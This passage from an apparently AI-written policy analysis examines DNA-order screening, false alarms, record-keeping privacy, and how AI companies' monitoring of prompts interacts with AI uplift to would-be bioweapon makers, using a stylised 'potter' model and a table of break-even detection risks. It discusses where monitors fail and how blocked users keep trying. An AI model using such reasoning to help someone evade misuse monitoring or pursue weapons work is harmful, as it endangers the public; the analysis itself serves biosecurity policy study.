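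Shared records are therefore much more useful if sellers can recognise the schools. EESC (2026), an opinion on the Biotech Act from the EU's Economic and Social Committee, recommends treating products of concern much like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and licensing the people who may receive them. Repeated orders from anyone without a licence would then stand out.

False alarms remain a problem because real cases are rare. Suppose sellers handle a million orders a year, ten of them for weapons, and screening flags 90 percent of those ten and 1 percent of the others. Somebody would then have to examine about 10,000 harmless orders to find nine dangerous ones. If better records cut the false alarms by 90 percent, there would still be more than 100 harmless orders for each dangerous one flagged.

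Keeping purchase records also puts privacy at risk. Eight years of orders can reveal what a company plans to develop long before it wants competitors to know, and a central database would put many companies' plans in one place. AI companies face a similar conflict between detection and privacy, because users ask about illnesses and unpublished research as well as crimes. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring of prompts that stay in the customer's own storage, so Anthropic would not need to keep copies. This protects confidentiality better, but it could make warnings from different customers harder to connect.

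The open letter also asserts that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know their orders can be traced. If so, keeping records would reduce how many people start, or how many attempts they are willing to make, even if nobody ever checked the records. The evidence on restrictive deterrence makes this plausible, though it comes from other kinds of crime.

### When monitoring outweighs the help

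Suppose AI doubles the potter's *p* from 10 to 20 percent, while each failed firing carries the usual 10 percent risk that the owner takes her kiln. Using AI also adds a risk that the AI company tells the owner. The table shows how large this added risk would have to be to cancel the whole benefit of AI. In the middle column, she consults the AI after every failure and runs the risk each time. In the last column, she runs it only once, before the first firing.

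| Attempt budget (*n*) | Additional risk after each failure | Single risk at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 40% |
| 10 | 21% | 33% |
| 20 | 15% | 27% |
| No limit | 14% | 26% |

Monitoring therefore has to be quite effective before using AI makes the potter worse off, especially if she can make only a few attempts. A weaker monitor still reduces its benefit to her. Nobody can easily measure how close real services come to these figures, because a company cannot count the dangerous conversations its monitors miss.

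The table also applies both the help and the risk to the same person. In practice, a monitor that detects a dangerous question usually blocks the answer too. Suppose that half of all potters with a budget of ten firings get full help and attract no attention. The other half get no help, but keep asking and run an additional 20 percent risk after each failure. The first group's chance of success rises from 46 to 69 percent, while the second group's falls to 28 percent. The average is 48 percent, so AI appears to make almost no difference even though it greatly helps one group and harms the other.

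The evidence for these opposing effects is uneven. Trials offer some evidence that AI reduces failed attempts, but little that it reduces failed purchases, since it did not help people in the Active Site trial choose materials more accurately. AI use almost certainly adds consultations, since a hosted model can help only people who query it. The claim that those consultations often lead to interdiction is conjecture.

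AI might also persuade people with no real prospect of success to start. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI were often wrong when they felt certain, but no trial has shown that such people begin weapons projects and get caught. If they did, arrests and danger could rise together. Suppose AI encourages 100 more potters to start, 95 with recipes that can never work and 5 with a *p* of 10 percent. With ten firings each, about 64 would lose their kilns and two would succeed. Someone who counted only the lost kilns might conclude that AI was making the owners safer.

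AI could also help police sort the reports that sellers, neighbours and AI companies send. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that newer screening methods, some of which use AI, can reduce the need for human review of DNA orders. Similar gains for police are plausible but unproven. In the version of Kaplan's model where false leads occupy half of the available agents' time, halving the time needed to dismiss each one would raise the share of plots interdicted from 48 to 53 percent. This assumes the software never discards a real report. If it discarded one in ten, most of the improvement would probably disappear.
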